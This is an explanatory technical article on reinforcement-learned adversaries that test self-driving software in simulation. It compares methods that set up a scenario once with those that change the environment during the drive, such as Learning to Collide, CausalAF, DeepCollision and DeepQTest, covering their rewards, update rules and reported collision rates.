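# Step-by-step control and scenario configuration in reinforcement-learned driving tests

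## How learned adversaries test a driving system, and how often they decide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more. Engineers have used it to train software to drive, and they can also use it to test existing driving software. In such a test, the learning program controls part of the traffic around a simulated car driven by that software, and it earns a high reward when the car crashes or nearly crashes. Researchers call the learning program an adversary, and the crashes it finds show developers where the driving software is weak.

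Learned adversaries differ in how often they decide. Some decide once per drive, for example where a cyclist stands and when the cyclist sets off, and a script runs the rest of the scenario. Some decide every few seconds, for instance by adding a vehicle or turning on rain while the car under test is moving. Others steer or accelerate a nearby vehicle at every tick of the simulator, in response to what the car has just done. How often an adversary decides affects which crashes a search can reach, how many drives it needs, how plausible its traffic looks and how easily someone else can replay a crash.

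These tests all run in simulation because rare events take a long time to find on public roads. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is 20% safer than an average human driver. It would also be unsafe to send a real pedestrian in front of a car to test how it responds.

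### The test loop

The *driving system under test* is the self-driving software whose failures the testers want to find, and the car it controls is the *tested car*. Every other road user in the simulation, such as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, is an *actor*. The simulator computes how everything moves and what the tested car's sensors would detect. The learner chooses some aspect of the actors or their surroundings. A *simulated drive* is one run of the simulator, which ends in a collision, an arrival or a time-out.

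Within a drive the same cycle repeats at every *step*, one tick of the simulator and usually a fraction of a second:

1. The simulator sends the driving system its sensor readings, such as the image from the front camera.
2. The driving system returns its commands for steering, throttle and brake.
3. The learner may send an action of its own, such as a new acceleration for a nearby vehicle.
4. The simulator moves the whole scene forward by one tick.

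When the drive ends, the learner receives the result, adjusts itself and starts another drive. In Zhong and colleagues' formulation, an action at time zero always sets up the scene, but every later action may be empty. A method that decides once per drive leaves all the later actions empty.

The learner only has to run the driving software, without seeing inside it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the term "black box", and treats the driving system and the simulator together as a fixed function $f$. The learner supplies a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, the function returns the resulting sequence of states $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, and the search succeeds when $\mathbf{s}$ breaks a safety rule such as "no collision".

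Most drives end without a crash, so a reward for collisions alone would nearly always be zero and give the learner almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore reward near misses as well. Corso and colleagues name the miss distance, the closest that the two parties came to each other, as a common choice. Another widely used measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their speed and path. Neither measure accounts for fault. An adversary that rams a stationary car receives the same reward as one controlling a cyclist that the tested car fails to detect. Some test designers therefore add conditions, for example that the tested car was moving at impact, or that it could have avoided the crash by reacting properly.

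Corso and colleagues call the search for any failure *falsification* and distinguish it from estimating how probable failures are. Papers on learned adversaries often report a *collision rate*, the share of simulated drives that end in a collision. A high rate means that the adversary is effective at causing collisions, but it does not measure how often the same car would crash in ordinary traffic.

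### State, action, reward, policy

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard terms. At decision $t$, the learner observes a *state* $s_t$, which here might be the positions and speeds of the tested car and the actors. It picks an *action* $a_t$ according to its *policy* $\pi$, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. It then receives a *reward* $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. The driving system under test is part of the environment and does not learn.

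The learner tries to maximize the total reward still to come,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The number of decisions in one simulated drive is the *horizon*, written $H$. Take a 20-second drive with ten steps a second. A learner that acts at every step has $H = 200$, one that acts every five seconds has $H = 4$, and one that only sets up the scene has $H = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 200$, a collision at the last decision counts for only about 0.14 of its full value at the first one.

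Two families of learning methods recur in this field. A *policy gradient* method raises the probability of the actions it sampled in proportion to the reward they earned. Its simplest form, REINFORCE, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole drive. If a drive with 200 decisions ends in a crash, the formula makes all 200 actions more likely, including the many that had nothing to do with it. Averaged over enough drives the irrelevant ones cancel out, but the estimate is noisy, and Murphy warns that learning can be slow for this reason. *Actor-critic* methods reduce the noise by also learning how much reward to expect, and crediting actions only with the difference. (The "actor" in that name is the policy. It has nothing to do with road users.)

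*Q-learning* instead estimates, for each state and action, the future reward $Q(s,a)$, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. After every decision it corrects the estimate. In the rule that Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023) give in *DeepQTest*, the estimate moves towards a target $y$, which is the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted best prospect from the new state $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[y - Q(s,a)]$$

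The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves each time. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can stand in for it. That version is DQN, short for deep Q-network.

Finding the highest-valued action is easy when the actions form a short list, such as "light rain" or "heavy rain", but awkward when they are continuous, such as a position in metres. Policy gradients handle continuous actions easily. The choice of learning method therefore depends partly on what the tester wants to vary.

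### One decision per drive is a contextual bandit

Set $H = 1$ and most of this machinery falls away. The policy gradient keeps a single term. In Q-learning there is no next state to look ahead to, so the rule shrinks to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(s,a)]$$

which is a running average of the scores that one set-up has earned in one situation. The learner no longer has to work out which of its decisions caused the crash, since it made only one.

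This simpler problem is called a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who sees a patient, picks a treatment and observes the outcome, where no single treatment is best for every patient. In a driving test, the context might be the route and the tested car's target speed, and no single placement of a cyclist is dangerous on every route. In Murphy's definition, a bandit differs from full reinforcement learning because the learner's action has no influence on the next context. *Greybox fuzzing as a contextual bandits problem* (2018), a paper on software testing, describes a bandit episode as having only one state, one action and one reward. In a driving test, an episode is a simulated drive.

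Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) present *Learning to Collide*, a method for placing a cyclist in the tested car's way, as reinforcement learning and train it with REINFORCE, but it fits this description. Zhong and colleagues note that its states are "sampled rather than transited from the last state". A learner that picks several parameters one after another before the scenario starts still makes one decision in this sense, because the simulator gives it no new information between choices.

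Even when the adversary makes only one decision, the actors can still react to the tested car. A script can hold a cyclist still until the car comes within a set *trigger distance*, so the cyclist's start depends on how the car drives. But once the cyclist moves, the script runs to its end, and nothing in the set-up can respond if the car brakes early.

An adversary that makes only a single decision may not need reinforcement learning. If the route is fixed, there is no context, and the task becomes ordinary optimization of an unknown function. Bayesian optimization, which Murphy treats as a bandit with infinitely many arms, fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial. Evolutionary algorithms can also be used, and they recombine and mutate the best set-ups found so far. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the context varies, because the trained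 policy can then propose a set-up for a route that was not in its training.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Testers describe scenarios at the three levels of detail that Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. A *functional scenario* is a description in words. Their example is a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with variables and ranges, such as a truck speed of 60 to 90 km/h and a gap of 20 to 80 metres. A *concrete scenario* gives every parameter an exact value, such as 80 km/h and 35 metres. Menzel and colleagues require exact values for the test phase so that others can reproduce the test.

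A learner that decides once per drive fits between the last two levels, because people write the logical scenario and the learner picks a point in it.

Step-by-step steering fits less well because the original definition of a concrete scenario is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the term could mean either the exact starting conditions or the exact course of events, and separates the two. Before the drive there is a specification, which leads to one definite course of events only if someone has also fixed a deterministic model of how each participant behaves. After the drive there is a recording, formally a function that assigns a complete scene to each moment in time. The same specification may well produce a different recording when the driving software is updated.

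When a learner steers an actor throughout the drive, the starting conditions are only a small part of the test. The rest is in the learner's policy, and only the recording contains the exact movements.

### Placing the methods on one scale

Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 works on testing in high-fidelity simulators and sorted them by how often the method controls the actors and how often its search algorithm receives feedback. A method may control the actors only at initialization, through behaviour that a condition activates once or several times during the drive, or at every step. Five of the 32 works use no feedback. In 24, the algorithm learns between drives, using the results of each batch to propose new set-ups, and eleven of these use an evolutionary algorithm. Only three works use feedback at every step, all of them with deep reinforcement learning. These three also need much more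 access to the simulator, because the learner has to read the simulator's state throughout the drive.

The classification by how often an actor can change course only partly matches the one by how often the search learns. Five works control actors at every step, but two of them change the actors' policy only between drives.

The reinforcement-learning methods fall into three groups. In *scenario-level configuration*, the learner sets all parameters once, before the drive begins. In *in-drive configuration*, it adds or changes actors, weather or signals at intervals, and scripts carry out each choice. In *step-level control*, or agent-level control, it moves one or more actors at every step. The step-level entries in the table below include the three from the survey: FailMaker-AdvRL (2019), Kuutti and colleagues (2020), and Chen and colleagues (2021). They also include adaptive stress testing,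 which *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a search for the most likely way to reach a collision.

| Method | When the learner decides | What it sets | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide, by Ding and colleagues | Once, before the drive | A cyclist's position, orientation and trigger distance | Policy gradient (REINFORCE) |
| DeepCollision, by Lu and colleagues | At fixed intervals during the drive | The surroundings, such as weather and time of day | Q-learning (DQN) |
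| Adaptive stress testing | At every step | Disturbances in the tested car's environment | Tree search or deep reinforcement learning |
| FailMaker-AdvRL | At every step | Each vehicle's distance from a reference path | Actor-critic |
| Kuutti and colleagues | At every step | The acceleration of a vehicle ahead | Actor-critic |
| Chen and colleagues | At every step | The accelerations of several vehicles | Actor-critic |

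DeepCollision acts repeatedly during a drive and is trained with deep Q-learning, using a reward based on collision probability, whereas Learning to Collide is a policy-gradient method that acts once. *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepCollision as learning "environment configurations", though this sounds like choosing a set-up. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces under the same title, describes a cycle that runs for the whole drive. The learner observes the tested car and its surroundings, makes one change, waits a fixed period, receives a reward and chooses again, until the car arrives or gets stuck.

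That makes it a sequential problem rather than a bandit problem, because each choice changes the situation in which the learner makes the next one. For example, rain that it turned on earlier may still be falling. Zhong and colleagues did not review DeepCollision, but the most similar works they did review are two that give vehicles a new speed or lane change at each interval of the drive. Those two use evolutionary search to set the whole schedule in advance, whereas DeepCollision picks each change after observing the effect of the previous one. It still cannot respond as quickly as a step-level adversary. If the tested car swerves halfway through an interval, the learner cannot exploit the swerve until the next interval.

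## Choosing the whole scenario before the drive: Learning to Collide

In Learning to Collide, the 2020 method by Ding and colleagues, the learner receives the tested car's route and target speed before each drive. It outputs four numbers: the position where a cyclist waits ($X$ and $Y$), the direction the cyclist faces ($\Theta$), and the trigger distance ($D$).

In Learning to Collide, the tester fixes the road, the car's path and its target speed, so the learner cannot send the car to a more difficult junction. Zhong and colleagues classify search spaces with a five-layer model: road layout, traffic signs and lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, movable objects, and weather and light. Learning to Collide varies only the movable objects.

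### Four numbers, drawn in order

The policy is a probability distribution over the four numbers, given the state $S$, which holds the route and the target speed. Ding and colleagues split it into four factors:

$$P(X,Y,\Theta,D \mid S) = P(X \mid S)\,P(Y \mid S)\,P(\Theta \mid S,X,Y)\,P(D \mid S,X,Y,\Theta)$$

Each factor is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The program draws the position first, then an orientation that depends on the position, and finally a trigger distance that depends on both. The raw samples have no units, so the program rescales each one to the permitted range of its parameter.

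The order follows the geometry of the crash. A cyclist on the left kerb has to face right to cross the car's path, so a good orientation depends on the position. A good trigger distance depends on how far the cyclist must ride and how fast the car is going. If the cyclist needs 1.5 seconds to reach the car's path, a car at 36 km/h covers 15 metres in that time and a car at 50 km/h covers about 21. A policy that ignored the car's target speed would start the cyclist too early for the slower car or too late for the faster one.

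This factorization draws $X$ and $Y$ independently, whereas a complete one would make $Y$ depend on $X$. That is harmless if the coordinates run along and across the route. But if they follow the map's axes and the road runs diagonally, the dangerous starting points lie on a diagonal strip. Two independent Gaussians can't match that shape, so they either include points outside the strip or cover only a short piece of it.

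### The reward, and what it leaves out

The score for a drive is

$$R = -d + 10\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}] - 20\,\mathbb{1}[\text{cyclist starts within 3 m of the route}]$$

where $d$ is the distance between car and cyclist in metres, and each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A miss by five metres scores −5, a miss by two metres scores −2, and a crash scores about 10.

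Without the last term, the easiest solution would be to put the cyclist directly in the car's path. With it, such a crash scores about −10, no better than a miss by ten metres.

The three-metre rule excludes only the most obvious unavoidable crashes. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If a fast cyclist sets off from just outside the three-metre zone when the car is ten metres away, braking may not prevent the crash, but the learner still receives the full bonus.

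### The update

The learner adjusts its policy with REINFORCE, plus a term that rewards variety:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(X,Y,\Theta,D \mid S) + \beta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

As before, lower-case $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, not the cyclist's orientation $\Theta$. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, which measures how spread out the policy is. The plus sign after $\theta$ makes this gradient ascent. The published pseudocode has a minus sign there, which would train the cyclist to avoid collisions if implemented literally.

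The logarithm turns the product of four factors into a sum, so a single score adjusts all four. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient of the log density at a sample $x$ with respect to the mean is $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If the cyclist started to the right of the mean and a crash followed, the mean moves right. After a miss, the score is negative, so the mean moves away from the sample.

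A Gaussian's entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which depends only on its width. Without an entropy term, REINFORCE tends to narrow the Gaussians around the first set-up that works. The entropy term pushes the widths back up so that the learner keeps trying variations, but it cannot give a Gaussian a second peak.

### Experiments against a route-following car

Ding and colleagues ran the method in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. They trained it on ten routes and tested it on four others, with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. They gave each method 30 runs and compared the learned policy with four alternatives:

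- grid search, which tries combinations of values at regular intervals;
- a scenario designed by hand;
- random sampling;
- independent Gaussians, which ignore the dependencies between the four numbers.

Only the last comparison tests the factorization, because it removes the dependencies but keeps the bell curves. Ding and colleagues found that their method generated dangerous scenarios more efficiently than grid search or hand design, and that it adapted to different routes. A grid search has to start again whenever the route changes. They also applied their method to three scenarios involving other vehicles.

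The tested car was a weak opponent because its controller took no account of other road users. It followed its path with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard control rule that corrects steering and throttle according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Hitting such a car on an unfamiliar route shows that the policy has learned to time an interception, but it is much weaker evidence that the policy would find flaws in software that detects cyclists and plans around them.

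In a later experiment, *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (2020), Ding, Chen and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, used a somewhat better driver. An "intelligent driver model", a formula that adapts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, controlled the car. The learner now chose the cyclist's initial position and velocity, and the cyclist then rode at constant speed with no trigger. The researchers sampled 1,000 scenarios across ten routes. Uniform random sampling caused collisions in 9% of drives. Hand-written rules from the CARLA driving challenge, which start the cyclist according to the car's location, averaged 35%, with large differences between routes. The REINFORCE policy with one Gaussian reached 97% after about a thousand training drives.

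### A high collision rate from one kind of crash

The 97% figure doesn't show whether the policy found every kind of crash. Suppose a car turning at a junction is vulnerable to cyclists from the left and from the right, but not to anyone in between. A single Gaussian wide enough to cover both groups has its peak in the safe middle, so the policy gets more reward by shifting the Gaussian to one side and keeping it there. It will then cause a crash in nearly every drive, but the tester will never learn that the car is also vulnerable to cyclists from the other side.

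In Learning to Collide, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian policy covers only one region of dangerous scenarios when there are several. They tried a mixture of several Gaussians, but the collision rate and coverage hardly changed because one component came to dominate. REINFORCE learns only from scenarios its current policy generates. Once one component starts causing crashes, its weight rises, and the policy samples the other components less often, so they have fewer chances to cause crashes. A more flexible distribution therefore does not help unless the learner also explores differently.

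| Method in the rerun | Collision rate | Regions of dangerous set-ups covered |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 100% | Several |
| REINFORCE, one Gaussian | 97% | One |
| REINFORCE, mixture of Gaussians | 98% | One |
| Flow-based generator, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler | 100% | One |
| Flow-based generator, adaptive sampler | 100% | Several |

The collision rates in the table are almost identical, and they say nothing about the last column.

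The flow-based generator in the bottom rows does not use the policy gradient. It has a sampler that selects which set-ups to try next and a separate generator that learns a distribution from all the results so far, whereas REINFORCE combines these two tasks.

The generator is a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that transforms samples from a simple Gaussian into samples from a much more complicated distribution. The transformation is invertible, so the network can also compute the exact probability $p(a \mid S)$ of any set-up $a$ on a route $S$. Training raises $w(a)\log p(a \mid S)$ over the sampled set-ups, with the weight

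$$w(a) = r(a) + \lambda\,q(a)$$

Here $r(a) = e^{-d}$ is the risk, where $d$ is the smallest distance between car and cyclist. Contact gives a risk near 1, and a miss by one metre gives 0.37. The term $q(a)$ is the probability of such a cyclist in real traffic, and $\lambda$ sets how much $q(a)$ counts. A separate flow learned this probability from recordings of junctions. A mild near miss still contributes a little, so the finished generator can supply scenarios at several levels of risk.

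The sampler moves its trial set-ups uphill on an exploration value,

$$c(a) = r(a) - \kappa\,p(a \mid S)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly it avoids familiar ground. When the generator has learned one group of dangerous set-ups, $p$ is high there and $c$ drops, so the sampler goes to look elsewhere. The simulator provides no gradients, so the program estimates the slope by trying small random changes around each point. In an artificial problem with four peaks, a sampler that followed risk alone got stuck on one of them. The adaptive sampler found all four.

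Ding and colleagues also used the generator to compare six driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. The six performed nearly the same with uniformly sampled cyclists but differed widely with generated ones. A model-based policy, which predicts how the cyclist will move and plans accordingly, did best with the generated cyclists. Training on the generated scenarios helped three of the others a little. It did not help PPO and A2C, which learn only from their current experience, and their collision rates rose gradually during training. Ding and colleagues suggest that the variety of dangerous situations destabilized them, and warn that the ranking may not hold in other environments.

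### Who depends on whom when there are many actors

The other limit Ding and colleagues acknowledge in Learning to Collide is that people have to write the factorization by hand. One cyclist with four parameters has six pairs to consider, and the published factorization links five of them. Five such actors have twenty parameters and 190 pairs. Omitting a dependency that matters makes the learner miss dangerous combinations, while including every pair gives it a lot of irrelevant information to process.

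*CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to build the scenario, but a human expert first draws a *causal graph*, with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a van parked between a car and a pedestrian blocks the car's view, so it is one of the causes of the crash even though it never moves and nobody hits it. The network then generates the scenario one object at a time, together with the positions and velocities that relate the objects to each other.

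Two masks make the network follow the expert's graph. The order mask sets the probability of an object type to zero until all its causes are in the scene. The visibility mask hides everything except an object's direct causes while the network sets that object's behavior, so a vehicle with no arrows in the graph cannot affect the result. Training again uses REINFORCE, but with a simpler reward of 1 if the smallest distance falls below a small threshold and 0 otherwise.

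The experiments used a two-dimensional simulator and a driver that slows down for any obstacle its radar detects within a certain range. A crash requires something to block the radar until the car is too close to brake in time. In the intersection scenario, another vehicle runs a red light. In the crossing scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and in the highway scenario, the car pulls out around a parked car into oncoming traffic.

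| Scenario | Learning to Collide | Same network as CausalAF, no masks | CausalAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 63% | 29% | 98% |
| Crossing | 69% | 35% | 83% |
| Highway | 85% | 53% | 91% |

The middle column shows that without the masks, the flexible network did much worse than the older method with its hand-made dependencies. So in these scenarios, knowing the structure helped more than having a powerful generator. CausalAF's lead over Learning to Collide is less certain. CausalAF had a high, stable collision rate at the intersection, but in the other two scenarios the reported spreads overlap, and Learning to Collide's spread at the crossing was 41 percentage points.

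When Ding and colleagues added irrelevant vehicles to the pedestrian scenario, the network without masks got steadily worse and CausalAF did not. This addresses only part of the scaling problem, because a person still draws the graph and the method assumes that it is correct. They name this as the method's main limitation. It is a serious one for testing, because a failure that experts haven't anticipated may depend on a causal link missing from the graph.

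The scenarios transferred between drivers. A driving policy trained in ordinary traffic crashed in 5% of ordinary intersection drives, 57% of those from Learning to Collide and 91% of those from CausalAF. When the same algorithm trained on CausalAF's scenarios instead, the crash rates were 1%, 3% and 8%.

### Choosing from lists: a pedestrian crossing

Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, also use REINFORCE to set up a whole scenario in CARLA, but their learner picks from lists of values. The scenario is a pedestrian crossing, and the tested system is CARLA's built-in collision avoidance function, which detects objects up to ten metres away. The learner chooses the car's starting position, the pedestrian's starting position, speed and acceleration, and the weather.

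*Learning to Collide* borrows its design from neural architecture search, in which one neural network learns to pick the settings of another. A recurrent network has a separate output for each of the five parameters, and each output assigns a probability to every value on that parameter's list. The program updates the network after every 25 drives. Unlike a single Gaussian, a list of probabilities can have several peaks, but the stated aim is to find the case with the highest return, so the training does not reward keeping more than one.

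A collision earns a reward of 0.25. Two smaller terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01, guide the search before it finds a collision. One depends on the final distance to the pedestrian. The other counts the steps when the pedestrian was closer than the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how much room a car needs to stop in time.

The learner found a crash that would be useful to a developer. The pedestrian started at 3.5 metres and the car at 9 metres. The pedestrian walked at an ordinary pace of about 1.24 metres per second and did not lunge into the road. The car correctly slowed down when it detected the pedestrian, but then accelerated again and hit them.

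The evidence for efficiency is weaker. The average reward began to level off after about 1,500 drives, which Karunakaran and colleagues compare with 248,832 possible combinations, assuming twelve values for each of the five parameters. However, the lists they print have 10, 10, 25, 4 and 10 values, which give 100,000 combinations. Either way, a tester who needs one crash does not have to try every combination, and they don't report how many drives a random search would have taken. The 1,500 drives also depend partly on their training settings. The learner starts with purely random choices and multiplies the share of random choices by 0.995 each time until it reaches 1%, which takes about 920 drives at one decision per drive.

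"Learning to Collide" then adds two parameters: a sudden change in the pedestrian's speed, and the step at which it happens. With the values listed in the paper, this gives twenty times as many combinations, yet learning took about as long as before. The new parameters also allow a decision made at the start to cause an event in the middle of the drive. The pedestrian can now hesitate or break into a run at step 40, but will do so whatever the car is doing at step 39.

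Unlike Learning to Collide, this learner receives only its own previous choice of parameters as its state. That choice carries no information about the next test, so a different crossing would require new training.

### Generators since 2025

Learning to Collide is still a common point of comparison. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it as one of five baselines in tests on eight types of traffic scenario, with ten routes each. The newer methods mostly replace its chain of Gaussians with something that can describe a far wider range of scenarios.

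Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, give a general formula that covers many of them. A generator $q_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ proposes a scenario $\xi$, given some context $c$, and training looks for

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q_\phi(\xi \mid c)}\left[L(\xi)\right]$$

where $L$ measures how badly the tested driver performs. In Learning to Collide the context is the route and speed, the generator is the chain of four Gaussians, and the reward takes the place of $L$. Do and colleagues object that very different failures can have the same $L$. One car may crash because it noticed a cyclist late, another because it accelerated with too much confidence, and the generator receives the same score for both. It may then settle on a narrow family of easy crashes, which is what happened to the mixture of Gaussians, or exploit a quirk of the simulator.

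SPHINX looks inside the driving software to examine which parts of the image influenced the driving network, how uncertain its commands were and how abruptly they changed. A vision-language model uses this evidence to diagnose a weakness, and a language model modifies the scenario to target it. This gives the search much more information than a single number would, but the method requires access to the network's internal activations, so testers cannot use it on a sealed driving system.

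*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a language model, the "student", to write scenarios as short programs that specify positions relative to the tested car. A validator rejects malformed programs before they reach CARLA. When the search stops finding new failures, a stronger "teacher" model revises the student's strategy to keep the search from getting stuck in one region. It is still unclear how much the teacher helps, because the ablation associates it with a share of the collisions but does not isolate its effect.

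Other generators produce an actor's complete movement instead of a few parameters for a script. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) starts from recorded traffic and represents each road user's path as a sequence of positions, headings and speeds. The generator proposes a hostile path, and the simulator reruns the scene with it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) fine-tunes its generator against a particular driving policy so that it learns that policy's weaknesses. A whole path can describe far more than a starting point and a trigger distance, but the generator still chooses it once, before the drive, and an actor on a fixed path can react even less than a cyclist with a trigger.

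The same idea works for sensor errors. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses a generator that receives the starting positions and velocities of two vehicles at an intersection and outputs 23 steps of errors in what the tested car observes. The generator is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a plausible sample remains. Collisions were much more frequent when the other vehicle came from the north, and those examples soon crowded out the others in the training data, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction.

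*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests the Gaussian assumption more directly by comparing a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian to the most dangerous samples found so far. When a vehicle came from the south, the failures were scattered with no clear centre, and the Gaussian represented them poorly. The diffusion model matched the true spread of failures better and had a higher failure rate in every scenario except the northern one.

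*Dynasto* (2026) uses reinforcement learning only to steer vehicles during the drive. A genetic algorithm sets their starting positions, lanes and speeds. It needs no gradient and can handle a mix of continuous values and discrete ones, such as lane numbers.

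## Changing the environment during the drive: DeepCollision and DeepQTest

DeepCollision chooses changes to the environment throughout the drive, rather than setting up the whole scenario before the tested car moves. It can wait until the car reaches a junction, add a pedestrian there, and turn on fog a few seconds later.

### One request at a time

DeepCollision's DQN makes one change per interval and sends it to the simulator as a web request. One example request in the README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, sets the rain to "light". DeepCollision tests Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator.

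The state in the README consists of twelve numbers: three for position, three for orientation, and one each for speed, rain, fog, wetness, time of day and the traffic signal. None of them describes another road user. The learner can therefore find out that fog is dangerous at a particular bend, but not whether the truck it added at its last decision is still next to the car.

According to the README, there are 52 types of request. Some only read the state, so the learner has fewer than 52 changes to choose from.

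### A reward based on safe distance

DeepCollision's reward is a "collision probability". Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, adopt a similar measure for their own system, AVASTRA, and give the formulas. For two vehicles in the same lane, they first compute a safe distance from the speed $v_f$ of the following vehicle and the speed $v_l$ of the leading one:

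$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v_f^2}{a} - \frac{v_l^2}{a}\right) + 5\ \text{m}$$

Here $a$ is the braking rate, which they set to 6 m/s² for every vehicle. If the actual distance is $d$, the collision probability is

$$p = \frac{d_{\text{safe}} - d}{d_{\text{safe}}}$$

Suppose the tested car approaches a stationary truck at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second. The safe distance is about 24 metres. At 10 metres from the truck, $p$ is 0.58, which means that the car has used up 58% of its safe distance, not that a crash is 58% likely. On contact, $p$ reaches 1.

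For vehicles in other lanes, the safe distance depends on how sharply the tested car is heading towards their lane. The program combines the worst value within the lane, $p_1$, and the worst value across lanes, $p_2$, as $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which is the chance that at least one of two independent events happens.

These formulas do not include weather and use the same braking rate on wet and dry roads. Rain or fog can therefore raise the reward only by changing how the car drives.

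### DeepCollision against random choice

According to DeepCollision's README, it caused more collisions than random choice and greedy choice, which picks whatever looks best for the next interval alone. Nguyen and colleagues later reran it against random choice on two roads in San Francisco and two in Tartu, using Apollo 7.0 and LGSVL. They excluded repeated contact with the same obstacle, collisions with actors that appeared inside the car's safety zone, and collisions where an actor hit the car from the side or behind. The table shows average collisions over five random seeds, with 15 drives for each. A count can exceed 15 because a drive may continue after a collision.

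| Road | Random choice | DeepCollision | AVASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-shaped residential junction, San Francisco | 3.2 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Complex corner intersection, San Francisco | 5.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| Multi-lane crossroad, Tartu | 5.2 | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Curved boulevard, Tartu | 7.0 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

DeepCollision caused more than twice as many collisions as random choice on the two San Francisco roads, but only slightly more at the Tartu crossroad, a wide road with clear separators and few tight turns. Even there, it caused its first collision after an average of 7 seconds, compared with 39 for random choice.

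### DeepQTest: a learner with a camera and lidar

DeepCollision could switch the simulator from noon to 8 p.m. instantly, or create a truck in the space the tested car already occupied. Lu and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on DeepCollision, designed DeepQTest to avoid such scenarios. They also gave the learner a much better view of the traffic.

DeepQTest's learner receives the image from the car's front camera, a bird's-eye view from its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser beams), and measurements of the car's own motion. Separate neural networks process these inputs. A recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier inputs, then combines the results and estimates the value of each available change. The learner can therefore react to a truck next to the car, which would not appear in DeepCollision's twelve numbers.

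It chooses from 142 changes. It can add vehicles, pedestrians or traffic cones, switch traffic lights, or damage a stretch of road ahead. A vehicle comes with a scripted behaviour, such as overtaking or switching lanes. Lu and colleagues kept most settings to short lists of values because longer ones require more computation during training. After each change the simulation runs for three seconds.

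### Three rewards

Lu and colleagues tried three rewards, each based on the most dangerous or uncomfortable moment in the interval. The first uses time to collision, $T$:

$$r = \begin{cases} -\ln\dfrac{\tilde{T}}{\tilde{7}} & \text{if } 0 < T \le 7\ \text{s} \\[2ex] -1 & \text{if } T > 7\ \text{s}\end{cases}$$

The tilde means that the program first rescales the value to between 0 and 1. If the scale starts at zero seconds, the reward is 0 at 7 seconds, 0.69 at 3.5 seconds, and 2.3 at 0.7 seconds. Halving the time always adds the same amount to the reward, so the learner has a strong incentive to make a near miss even closer.

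The second reward has the same form but uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a threshold of 10 metres. The third uses *jerk*, the rate at which the car's acceleration changes, which passengers feel as rough driving. This reward becomes positive at 5 m/s³ and grows exponentially above that.

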